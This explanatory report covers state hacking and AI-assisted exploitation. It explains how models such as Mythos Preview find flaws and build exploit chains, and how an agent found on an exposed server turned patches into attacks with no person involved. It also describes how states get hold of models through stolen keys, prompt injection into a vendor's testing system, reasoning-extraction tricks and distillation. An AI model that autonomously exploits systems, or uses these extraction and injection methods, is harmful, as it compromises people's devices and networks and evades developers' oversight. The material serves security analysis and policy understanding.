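# State use of AI for hacking and the risk of mass compromise of phones, vehicles and connected devices

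## Flaws, exploits and devices: the background

Between December 2025 and March 2026, hackers whom Google suspects of spying for Russia attacked iPhones through ordinary Ukrainian websites, including those of an appeals court and a regional news agency. Opening a page was enough to compromise an iPhone if the attack code worked on its version of iOS, Apple's operating system. According to Reuters' *Researchers uncover iPhone spyware capable of penetrating millions of devices* (2026), an estimated 220 to 270 million iPhones worldwide still ran exposed versions when researchers disclosed the campaign on March 18, although Apple had already released fixes.

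State hacking is when a government, or people working for it, break into computers and other devices to spy, steal or disrupt. For most of its decades-long history, it depended on a small number of specialists. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can now do part of the specialists' work by finding flaws in software and helping turn them into working attacks. Whether that would let a hostile state take over millions of phones, cars and household devices depends on how attackers build an attack and how devices get fixed.

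### The life of a flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the design forbids, such as reading another app's data. Most vulnerabilities start as mistakes. For example, a programmer writes code that mishandles the device's memory, and the flaw is then present on every device that runs that version. Eventually someone finds it, whether the manufacturer, an outside researcher who reports it, or a person who keeps it secret to use or sell. An exploit is a working method, usually code, of using the vulnerability. Once the manufacturer learns of the flaw, it can write a correction, called a patch, but each device stays vulnerable until its owner installs it.

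A flaw can pass through six stages: introduced, found, exploited, reported, patched and installed. Many flaws are never exploited, because the manufacturer fixes them first. The flaws in the Ukrainian case were exploited before Apple fixed them, by code that researchers call DarkSword. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) traces the code's use back to at least November 2025. Google reported the flaws to Apple late that year, and Apple fixed them in stages, finishing with iOS 26.3 in February 2026. In late March, TidBITS's *DarkSword Exploit Threatens iPhones Still Running iOS 18* (2026) cited Apple figures showing that 24% of iPhones still ran iOS 18, the generation that DarkSword attacks. Some of those phones were safe, because Apple had issued fixes for iOS 18 too. Installation is slow enough that other companies have begun to press users to update.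 WhatsApp will require people on vulnerable iOS versions to do so, as The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026) reports.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers first use before a patch exists. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's yearly review (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counted 90 zero-days in 2025, within the previous four years' range of 60 to 100. An n-day is a vulnerability that the manufacturer has patched but that remains open on devices without the update; "n" is the number of days since the patch.

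A flaw can start as a zero-day and remain useful to attackers long after it is patched. Attackers used one flaw in the iPhone's browser engine as a zero-day before Apple fixed it in January 2024. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), a study of another set of iPhone exploits, reports that a surveillance company's customer was using the same flaw in February 2025. The suspected Russian group used it on Ukrainian websites that summer. At the end of the year, almost two years after the patch, a criminal group operating from China was using it on fake finance sites.

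States use n-days when these are sufficient. *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits* (Lecigne, 2024) described attacks by a suspected Russian state group on visitors to Mongolian government websites, which relied on flaws that had already been patched. In November 2026, the security firm Sekoia published details of a newer campaign against iPhones and Android phones. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026) reports that every flaw used in the campaign had a patch, and *Russia-Linked Hackers Hit iOS, Android Devices With Exploit Chains via Watering Holes* (Arghire, 2026) attributes the campaign to Russia-linked hackers. Watering holes are websites that attackers have infected in order to attack their visitors.

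### From a bug to a campaign

Many bugs do nothing worse than crash a program. To turn a bug into an exploit, an attacker has to control what happens after the mistake, which device makers have tried hard to prevent. A modern phone has several layers of defence. The browser handles web pages inside a sealed compartment, or sandbox, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, controls access to everything else. A single flaw usually gets an attacker past one layer, so going from a web page to control of the whole phone takes an exploit chain, meaning several exploits used in sequence. DarkSword's chain uses six vulnerabilities.

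Exploit chains also tend to work only on particular software versions. Coruna's builders needed 23 exploits to cover iPhones running iOS 13 to iOS 17.2.1. Google found that one early user of DarkSword had a faulty script that sent some phones an exploit meant for a different version of iOS.

An exploit is only one part of a hacking campaign, and the rest takes a lot of less glamorous work. Lookout's *Attackers Wielding DarkSword Threaten iOS Users* (2026) describes this work in the Ukrainian case. The group had to break into legitimate websites and add a hidden element to their pages. It needed a server to receive stolen data, which it set up under another hacked Ukrainian domain. It also needed software to gather messages, passwords, photos and cryptocurrency wallets from the phone and then delete its own files, all within minutes. To make use of what was stolen, a spy agency then needs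 people who can read the messages and judge what matters, while a thief needs a way to cash out.

The people who do this work need not be the people who wrote the exploits. iVerify (2026), a phone-security company, noticed that the server code in the Ukrainian attack had comments in Russian while the exploit code came with instructions in English, and concluded that the developer and operator were probably different parties. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes an operation whose operators wrote none of their iPhone exploits. They built the means of delivering them, more than 480 web domains for malicious advertising aimed at people in over 47 countries between May and November 2026.

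### States and criminals

A state-linked group consists of hackers who work for a government, take direction from it, or do work that investigators attribute to it. Such groups have more money and patience than criminals, since a state can pay for years of work that earns nothing. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 campaign in which hackers linked to China targeted technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code, which could help them find new flaws later. State-linked hackers also rarely have to fear arrest at home. A government may want secrets, lasting access to a network or the ability to sabotage it, while criminals mostly want to be paid soon.

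Western agencies and security firms most often attribute state hacking to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, whose methods differ. Charrier and colleagues attributed at least 10 of the 2025 zero-days to Chinese espionage groups, which concentrated on routers, firewalls and other equipment at the edge of company networks. They attributed five zero-days to North Korea in 2024 and none in 2025.

Such counts are rough, since Google could say who was behind only 42 of the 90 zero-days, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*. Google attributed 18 of those 42 to commercial surveillance vendors, which was more than it attributed to states' own espionage groups for the first time since it began tracking. These vendors develop spyware and sell it, largely to governments, so a government without its own specialists can buy the capability.

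The distinction between state and criminal hackers can also be unclear. The suspected Russian group used DarkSword to steal both private messages and cryptocurrency. Google classes the group as a suspected espionage actor, while Lookout thinks it may be a criminal proxy or a privateer, a gang that steals for its own profit with a government's backing. The label "state-linked" is an investigator's judgement, and the strength of the evidence for it varies.

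### Why phone attacks used to be few

For years, attacks that took over a whole iPhone were rare, expensive and aimed at a few chosen people. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki explain why in *How Leaked Exploit Chains Fueled the Age of AI-Accelerated iOS Attacks*. Apple made exploitation harder with every release, and a handful of companies and government contractors kept the techniques for getting around its defences as trade secrets. The few people able to build such an attack mostly worked for those firms, for Apple or for defensive security companies. Outsiders could look for bugs because much of the iPhone's code is public, but they could do little with a bug without the private techniques.

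Scarcity also shaped how attackers behaved. Each use of an exploit chain risks discovery, which leads to a patch, so anyone who had paid a high price for one had good reason to use it against a minister or a dissident rather than large numbers of people.

Besides the supply of exploits, the other limit on hacking was the supply of skilled operators, who choose targets, run the servers, fix what breaks and sort through the data that comes back. More victims meant more work for these operators, whose hours are finite.

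In 2026 the first limit, the scarcity of exploits, began to weaken. Within a year, Coruna passed from a surveillance company's customer to a suspected Russian group and then to criminals, and Google infers an active market in second-hand exploits. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki report that both Coruna and DarkSword then leaked in full, including private techniques. The same Russian group had left its DarkSword code undisguised on an open server, apparently unconcerned about losing it. iVerify offers three explanations: the group expected nobody to notice, it had plenty of other exploits, or it did not know what it had. Only the second would mean that exploits are no longer scarce. iVerify, for which Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki also write, also sells tools for detecting such attacks. The resale and the leaks are therefore better evidence that exploits are becoming less scarce than the group's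 carelessness is.

None of this needed AI to build the exploits. Lookout reported signs that a language model had helped write some of the surrounding code, such as the page that received stolen files, but reported none in the exploits themselves. The worry is that AI could remove both shortages at once. With a model that turns bugs into exploits, the supply would no longer depend on the few people who know how to write them. An agent, meaning an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser, could take over much of the operators' work. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that Google has already found one AI system exploiting patched flaws without human input.

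The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, finds that its members' safety policies converge on two dangers: a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that carries out whole attacks alone. The Forum notes that human-run attacks are "limited by operator expertise and availability", while an autonomous system could work around the clock on many targets at once. The second danger probably matters more for a hostile state, which already has experts but not enough of them to attack everyone. Yet the Forum also observes that most of these policies concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally set no threshold for skilled, well-funded groups.

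The same models also help manufacturers find and fix bugs, so Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki expect the average bug to last less time. But attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. They could wait for Apple to release a patch, have a model build an exploit for the flaw, and use it on everyone who has not yet updated, so faster patching does little for people who delay updates.

### Vulnerable, reachable, compromised

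How bad a mass attack would be depends on how many devices it takes over, and public figures often give a different number. Three counts need separating. Here they are for the DarkSword attack on Ukrainian websites:

| Count | What it includes | Published figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerable | Devices that have the flaw | 220 to 270 million iPhones worldwide (Reuters) |
| Reachable | Vulnerable devices the attacker can get at, here through visits to an infected page | None |
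| Compromised | Devices the attacker controls | One potential infection (Lookout) |

The top figure estimates how many phones ran certain versions of iOS. TechRepublic's *New Apple Hack* gives it as 14.2% to 17.3% of all iPhones, which implies about 1.56 billion iPhones in total. iVerify's announcement said the exploit kit "impacts" up to 270 million devices, which could easily be mistaken for a count of victims. btw.media's *iPhone spyware threatens millions of devices worldwide* points out that this is an upper limit, and that iVerify published no count of visits to the infected sites or of phones on which the full exploit chain ran. The bottom figure is very likely too low, because it includes only what one company saw of an attack that erases its own traces, and nobody outside the group knows how much higher the true number is.

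The middle count depends on how the attacker delivers the exploit, and it can grow without any new flaw. A court's website reaches people who have business with that court, while advertising reaches nearly everyone. *Half-Click Attacks* (Parker, 2026) describes exploits that run as soon as an advertisement loads, including one on Instagram that ran while the user was only scrolling. Advertising platforms let buyers choose an audience by device and system version, so an attacker can pay to reach only the phones on which the exploit works. Attackers may also choose to reach fewer phones than they could, as in the Coruna attack in Ukraine, which went only to selected iPhone users in one location.

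Few measurements of actual compromise exist. In one of them, iVerify found 1.07 spyware infections per 1,000 scans by consumers who used its free check (Smalley, 2026, *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware*). The company scanned hundreds of thousands of devices, so it probably found hundreds of infections. About three quarters involved criminals using Coruna or DarkSword. The rate does not apply to phones in general, because people who run such a check may already suspect an infection, which would raise it, and spyware that erases its traces would lower it.

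## How AI models find flaws and turn them into working attacks

A language model by itself only produces text. To find flaws, it has to work as an agent, with tools to read code, run programs and see what happens when they fail. The fullest public description of such a system concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026 and at first gave only to selected companies and open-source developers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple set-up.

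### The search loop

The Anthropic researchers put a program and its source code on a machine with no internet connection. They gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to test the guess. If the result was unclear, it added logging or used a debugger and tried again. It finished by reporting either that it had found nothing or that it had found a flaw, with a demonstration that others could repeat.

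For large programs, the researchers first had the model rank the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws. A file that handles data from the internet ranks high, while one that only defines constants ranks low. The researchers then ran many copies of the model in parallel, each on a different file. Finally, another copy read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and worth attention.

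Programmers have long used automatic tools to find bugs. The best known, fuzzers, feed a program millions of random inputs and record the crashes. Fuzzers don't analyze what the code is meant to do, so they can miss flaws that only appear under an unusual combination of conditions. FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service relies on, is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world, yet the AI model Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that had gone unnoticed for 16 years. The oldest flaw the model found was 27 years old, in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security.

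This loop is most reliable where a computer can check the answer, because language models sometimes report flaws that don't exist. Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. A standard tool detects these errors as they happen, so the system can discard a wrong guess without a person looking at it. When Anthropic sent Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, 112 bugs that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found, all of them were real.

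Logic errors are harder to check. If a login page lets someone in without a password, nothing crashes, and only someone who knows what the page is for can tell it has failed. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview is good at distinguishing what code should do from what it does, but they acknowledge that their near-perfect check does not work on logic errors.

### From a crash to control

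To turn a flaw into an exploit, the model has to use it to gain a useful ability, such as reading or changing a piece of memory. Security researchers call these abilities primitives, and an attack usually needs more than one. Operating systems randomize where their code and data sit in memory, for instance, so an attacker who can change memory but not read it doesn't know what the change will affect. The model has to find a second flaw that reveals the layout and then combine the two. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's main concern about Mythos Preview was that it could both build primitives and combine them into complete attacks.

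Mythos Preview chained two to four Linux flaws together to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine, and did so nearly a dozen times. It also found many Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did succeed against FreeBSD, another operating system, where it found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gives anyone on the internet complete control of an affected server. That took several hours, with no human help after the first request.

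The FreeBSD case also shows why trying to build an exploit is useful in itself. An expert reading the code might have dismissed the flaw because FreeBSD has standard protections against that kind of error. Those protections happened not to apply in that part of the code, and the researchers learned this only because the model tried to exploit the flaw.

People still did much of the work, including choosing the targets and building the system that ran the model. With web browsers, the model found the flaws and built the first stage of the exploit by itself, and researchers then worked with it to make the attack more severe. One resulting web page let an attacker write to the core of a visitor's operating system. Anthropic also hired security professionals to check reports before sending them to developers. Their severity ratings exactly matched the model's in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed.

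Much of that human work was checking and reporting, which an attacker can largely skip. A spy agency doesn't need to screen out bad reports before they reach software developers, and it can test an exploit by running it. The person instructing the model doesn't need to be an expert either. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one the next morning.

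### Working back from a patch

A patch fixes a flaw but also reveals where it was, because anyone with the old and new versions of a program can compare them. Specialists have long done this by hand, and the time they needed helped protect people who updated late. A model can do the same work faster. It can start from a few changed lines instead of a whole program, with a flaw already known to exist. It can also test an attack on both versions, since an attack on the right flaw should work on the old one and fail on the new one.

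Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux kernel flaws, filed in 2024 and 2025, to test how well it could exploit them. The model picked out 40 that looked exploitable. It then wrote exploits for more than half of those, each giving an ordinary user full control.

Attackers don't necessarily need a restricted model for this. Anyday Security, a company that supplies exploits to defenders, reports in *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (2026) that it gave hundreds of patched flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and Linux to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. For each flaw, the model got only the public advisory and the patch. It produced at least a repeatable crash for more than 200 of them. That total includes crashes as well as working exploits, so it overstates how often the model produced a usable attack. But for 80% of the working exploits, nobody had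 published an earlier exploit that the model could have copied.

By autumn 2026 an attacker had automated the whole process of turning a software patch into a working exploit, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's quarterly review, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on November 16. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes the system, called exploit_agent, which Google's analysts found on a server that its operator had left exposed. It was connected to several models, some of them commercial frontier models and some running on the operator's own machines. Whenever a patch for a popular web application came out, the system compared the code before and after, identified the likely flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it without a person involved. Two months earlier, Google had said that it had not seen a fully autonomous attack system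 used against real targets.

The same server held data stolen from victims, so the operation had evidently succeeded at least once. Its operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. A comment in Russian in the settings file is weak evidence of the operator's identity. Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use models on patched flaws than to hunt for zero-days, because patched flaws give them a limited amount of material to work through.

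The system attacked websites, which are usually easier targets than phones because the code of many web applications is public and an attacker often needs one flaw instead of a chain. It is therefore not evidence that anyone has automated the same process for iOS or Android. It could still affect phones indirectly, since the suspected Russian group reached Ukrainian iPhones by breaking into websites first.

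Another case from the same Google report shows how little time there can be to update. In late August, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut, a program that organisations use to manage printers. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, researchers, including some at the security firm Huntress, had used language models to build working exploits. Three days later, a campaign hit hundreds of organisations, and its operators probably also used language models to write their exploits. Riley adds that the attackers took control of one organisation's network within minutes of first getting in. If phone exploits became that quick to build, someone who installed an update a month late would be exposed for most of that month.

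### How much better the models have become

Mythos Preview was much better at turning flaws into working exploits than the model before it, Claude Opus 4.6. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic had asked Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

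A second test covered about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause, from a basic crash at tier 1 to full control of the program at tier 5. Opus 4.6 got past tier 2 once. Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten separate, fully patched programs. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for these tasks. Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which suggests that other developers' models will acquire it as they improve.

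These are a company's tests of its own product, so outside measurements carry more weight. The most useful one for exploit-building is ExploitBench, which Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd published in May 2026. They wanted to replace tests that check only whether a model can find a crash. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets from a crash towards taking control.

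The benchmark uses 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. All were reported in 2024 or later and have been patched. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, models attack the normal release of V8 with its defences switched on, and a program checks whether they have passed each of 16 checkpoints. The first checkpoints require only reaching the faulty code, while the last requires running any code the attacker chooses. Lee and Brumley tested nine models, each with a limit of 300 turns.

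Mythos Preview ran its own code on 21 of the 41 flaws, according to a post on the AppSec Adventures blog, *ExploitBench* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was publicly available, did so on two. Since all the flaws were already public, a model might in principle have reproduced an exploit from its training data. That can't explain every result, because Bugcrowd reports that one of the exploits was the first anyone had built for that flaw on the type of processor used in most PCs.

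In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart used the same benchmark to compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the best closed models managed to run their own code by exploiting an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes had turned off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such requests, so an ordinary customer would get less help.

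Percentage scores on ExploitBench usually give the average share of checkpoints passed. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 32% in July without fully exploiting a single flaw. LLM Stats, a website that collects test results, lists a later Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, at 78%, but that score can't be compared directly with Mythos Preview's 21 flaws out of 41. All these results are at least several months old, and developers have released stronger models since, so they are better read as a minimum than as the current limit.

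### Simulated networks

Building an exploit is only part of an attack. The UK institute also tests whether models can move from one computer to the next after breaking in. One test is a 32-step route through a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In July the leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the strongest completed the whole route in six or seven attempts out of ten.

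Publicly available models could not do this a few months earlier. In March, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best of them could complete only a little over half of a realistic simulated attack on a company. That was nearly six times as many steps as the best model had completed 18 months before. The Centre also found that the models were noisy, so defenders could detect them fairly easily.

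Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the July results that models can now break into a weakly defended company network from start to finish. A well-defended network, with people watching for intruders, would be a harder test. Phones differ from company networks, so the results matter for mass attacks on phones mainly because a model that can find its way through a network unaided could probably take over some of the skilled operators' more routine work.

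### What it costs

Published costs vary with the task:

| Task | Model | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searching OpenBSD: a thousand runs, several dozen findings | Mythos Preview | Under $20,000 (Carlini and colleagues) |
| Searching FFmpeg: several hundred runs | Mythos Preview | About $10,000 (Carlini and colleagues) |
| Fully exploiting one known V8 flaw | Mythos Preview | Typically about $220 (*ExploitBench*) |
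| Building one attack from an advisory and a patch | GLM-5.3 | Median $25.42 (Anyday Security) |
| One attempt at a simulated attack on a company | Best public model, early 2026 | About £65 (Woodward and Rogoyski) |

The first two rows give the most realistic costs of finding new flaws because they include the runs that found nothing. The OpenBSD search cost a few hundred dollars per finding. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. None of the figures includes the salaries of the people who set up the system and used the results.

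Even so, these are tiny sums for a government. The time saved may matter more. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview wrote, within hours, exploits that professional testers estimated would have taken them weeks.

### From test results to phones and cars

Some of these results apply almost directly to Android phones, because Chrome on Android uses V8 and Android is built on the Linux kernel. Both are layers that protect the phone. iPhones use Apple's own kernel and browser engine, which ExploitBench doesn't cover. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws in every major operating system and every major browser, but they withheld details of the flaws that developers had not yet patched.

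A top result on ExploitBench is still well short of taking over a phone. V8 runs inside the browser's sandbox, so an attacker who controls V8 must then escape the sandbox and defeat the kernel. The last step in such a chain needs an exploit like the Linux ones, which turn limited access to a device into full control. The web page that reached the kernel shows that Mythos Preview can help build a whole chain, though researchers guided it.

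Carlini and colleagues also expect some defences to weaken. Defences that make an attack impossible should hold up, but those that only make it tedious may not, because a model can complete tedious steps quickly. This makes phones less secure to the extent that attacks on them used to be rare because they took so much expert labour.

Evidence is much thinner for firmware, the low-level software built into a device's chips. Manufacturers rarely publish its source code, so a model first has to reconstruct the code from the finished product, a process called reverse engineering. Mythos Preview can do this, and Carlini and colleagues report that it found firmware flaws that let them take full control of smartphones. They don't say how many flaws it found or which phones were affected. In March, before Mythos Preview came out, the National Cyber Security Centre found that models performed much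 worse when they had to reverse engineer software.

None of the tests described here covers the radio chip that connects a phone to the mobile network, or the electronics in a car. The search loop is harder to run on these parts because the model needs either the real hardware or a good simulation of it, and a small chip may reveal little about why it crashed. A state could afford a laboratory equipped for this work, so these difficulties are more likely to slow it down than to stop it.

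### What critics disputed

Outsiders could check little of the Mythos announcement when it came out, because developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic would not describe the rest. For some of them, it published cryptographic fingerprints that would let it prove later that it had the findings in April, and it promised to release the underlying reports within 135 days of notifying each developer. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Woodward and Rogoyski, writing about AI developers in general, suggest that companies with huge costs to cover have mixed their product releases with announcements that spread fear about what AI can do.

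Some critics doubted that AI had changed much in practice. SafeBreach, a security company, pointed out in *AI & The Vulnerability Lifecycle* (2026) that the count of zero-days rose from 76 in 2024 to 90 in 2025 but stayed below the 98 of 2023, and called this a "rebound, not surge". That was fair about 2025, but the figures predate Mythos Preview. They also leave out attacks built from patches, where Google expects models to help attackers most. By the end of September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had concluded in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

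ZeroPath, which sells security tools, made a different objection: almost none of the flaws that AI companies had reported came close to the most damaging ones in history. It tested whether models could break into software that the internet depends on, with no prior information, and the best models failed every version of the test. But ZeroPath also cites Mozilla's figure that one AI model found 271 of the 423 security flaws fixed in Firefox 150, which is hard to explain as mere hype.

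A discovery in July weakened the objection about severity. According to Wordfence's *A New Threat Landscape Meets A New Kind of Defender* (2026), someone adapted a prompt that had produced a mathematical breakthrough, used it to look for vulnerabilities, and within ten hours found a flaw in the core of WordPress, the widely used website software. The flaw lets an attacker run code on a site remotely, and was the first of its kind in a decade. Wordfence has a commercial interest in such threats because it sells protection for WordPress sites, but a flaw like this would be valuable to anyone who wants to infect websites to reach their visitors' phones.

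The later results largely confirm Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview's abilities. The critics have a stronger case about how attackers use such models. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the AI-run campaigns known by August 2026 relied on familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software, and that AI did not yet get attackers into systems with sound basic security. But attackers can still compromise many phones through old weaknesses, because so many owners are slow to install updates.

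## How a hostile state gets hold of a capable model

Anthropic does not offer its Claude models in China, Russia or Iran. A suspected Russian state group used Claude for espionage anyway, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September review of abuse the company had found since the previous December. A government shut out of the strongest models can also train a copy on a model's answers, steal the file that contains the model, download a free one or build its own. These routes lead to models of different strength, and only some let the developer see what the state is doing.

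### Using a foreign model under a false name

Companies usually keep a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on computers they control. Customers send requests over the internet and get answers back. A customer's program identifies itself with an API key, a string of characters the developer uses to identify which customer to bill. Anyone who has the key can use the model at that customer's expense.

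Companies constantly leak keys by leaving them in public code, phone apps and chatbots. Anthropic describes a French-speaking criminal, apparently an affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys and passwords. ShinyHunters affiliates also stole AI keys from companies they had broken into, and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A lone activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys, switching between keys so that the traffic blended in with the real owners' traffic.

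A state could steal keys the same way or buy them from brokers. The brokers supply resellers known as transfer stations, which pass on their customers' requests. These resellers also open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards. Buyers can be cheated. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to Claude but connected customers to a different model, and its software stole their Anthropic logins for resale.

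A state that takes this route gets the newest public model on the day it comes out, for very little money. It doesn't get the models that developers reserve for approved users, though people have tried to. A Russian-speaking criminal who used to hack hotel-booking platforms put malicious instructions into an AI vendor's automated testing system and got the vendor's keys for several AI companies' models. The same criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic counted more than a dozen approaches, all of which failed. A state agency could keep trying for longer against the same vendors, outside testers and partners who get access early.

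Public models also have safeguards that block some requests. Anthropic found people using its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models for malicious hacking, but found no such use of Mythos or of Fable, its strongest generally available model, which has tighter safeguards against hacking. However, the company can only count the misuse it detects, and it has an interest in its safeguards looking good.

For a state, the greatest drawback of using a hosted model is that the developer can examine the requests. The developer can then ban the account, demand proof of identity or pass what it learns to its own government. An intelligence service that used Claude to build an iPhone exploit chain would reveal its unfinished exploits, and perhaps its targets, to an American company.

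People who choose a Chinese model may still have their requests sent to an American one. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind Kimi, had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One user, whom Anthropic believes to be affiliated with the Chinese army, thought Kimi was analysing camera footage of a person under surveillance. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, forwarded requests that exposed working passwords for a Russian government database.

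Exposure evidently didn't deter the Russian espionage group, which used AI at every stage of its operations. But a state has good reason to run a model on its own machines for the work it most needs to hide.

### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. They send the teacher many questions, save its answers, and adjust the student's weights so that it gives a higher probability to each word in those answers. If the teacher answered question x with the words y₁ to yₙ, the aim is to minimise the sum of −log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁), where p is the probability the student assigns to the next word. The sum would be zero if the student were certain to write the same answer.

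*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, popularised distillation. In the paper, the student model learns from the probabilities the teacher model assigns to every possible answer. An outside customer usually sees only the text the teacher produces, which carries less information than the probabilities, so the customer needs more of it.

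A developer can train an existing open-weight model on a stronger model's answers instead of building one from scratch. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to improve an open-weight model from Alibaba. A state with modest computing power could do something similar.

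The most valuable text is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, so Anthropic gives customers a summary and keeps the full version encrypted. Chinese companies have looked for ways around this. One sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different trick, and based a larger campaign on the few that worked.

The largest campaign Anthropic has measured came from operators affiliated with Alibaba. At its peak, they exchanged nearly 3 million messages a day with Claude from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, which works out at roughly 850 per account. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. The company's counts for five of the Chinese developers it accuses are:

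| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Main method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Prompts that made Claude write out its reasoning |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Forwarding customers' requests and saving Claude's answers |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Forwarding customers' requests and extracting the reasoning |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Extracting Claude's reasoning and having Claude clean it up for training |
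| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replaying its own users' sessions through Claude |

These figures have grown quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that Anthropic, in an earlier letter to US senators and officials, put the Alibaba campaign at nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. The figures measure how much text the companies collected, which is a poor guide to how much their models learned. Anthropic found in its experiments that far smaller collections could improve a student model significantly.

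#### The accusation and the replies

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the accusation official on September 8, 2026. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, the name Zhipu uses abroad. The agencies argue that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and makes Chinese models look cheaper to build than they are. They say DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training costs leaves out the cost of the data it took from American models. The agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' records, so the advisory is not necessarily independent confirmation of Anthropic's account.

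The agencies believe the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that this falls short of alleging that Beijing directed them. The difference may not matter much for access to the results, because several of the accused companies publish their models' weights.

None of the six companies answered requests for comment. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and the foreign ministry dismissed them as smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes the commerce ministry's position that distillation is a neutral technique that developers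 everywhere use, including American ones.

The commerce ministry had made a more specific argument in an earlier statement about Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. The ministry pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases, apparently to suggest that there was no time to copy. That argument has some force for the newest American models but much less for a model like Claude Opus 4.6, which had been available since February. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation of the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* and notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that everyone does it.

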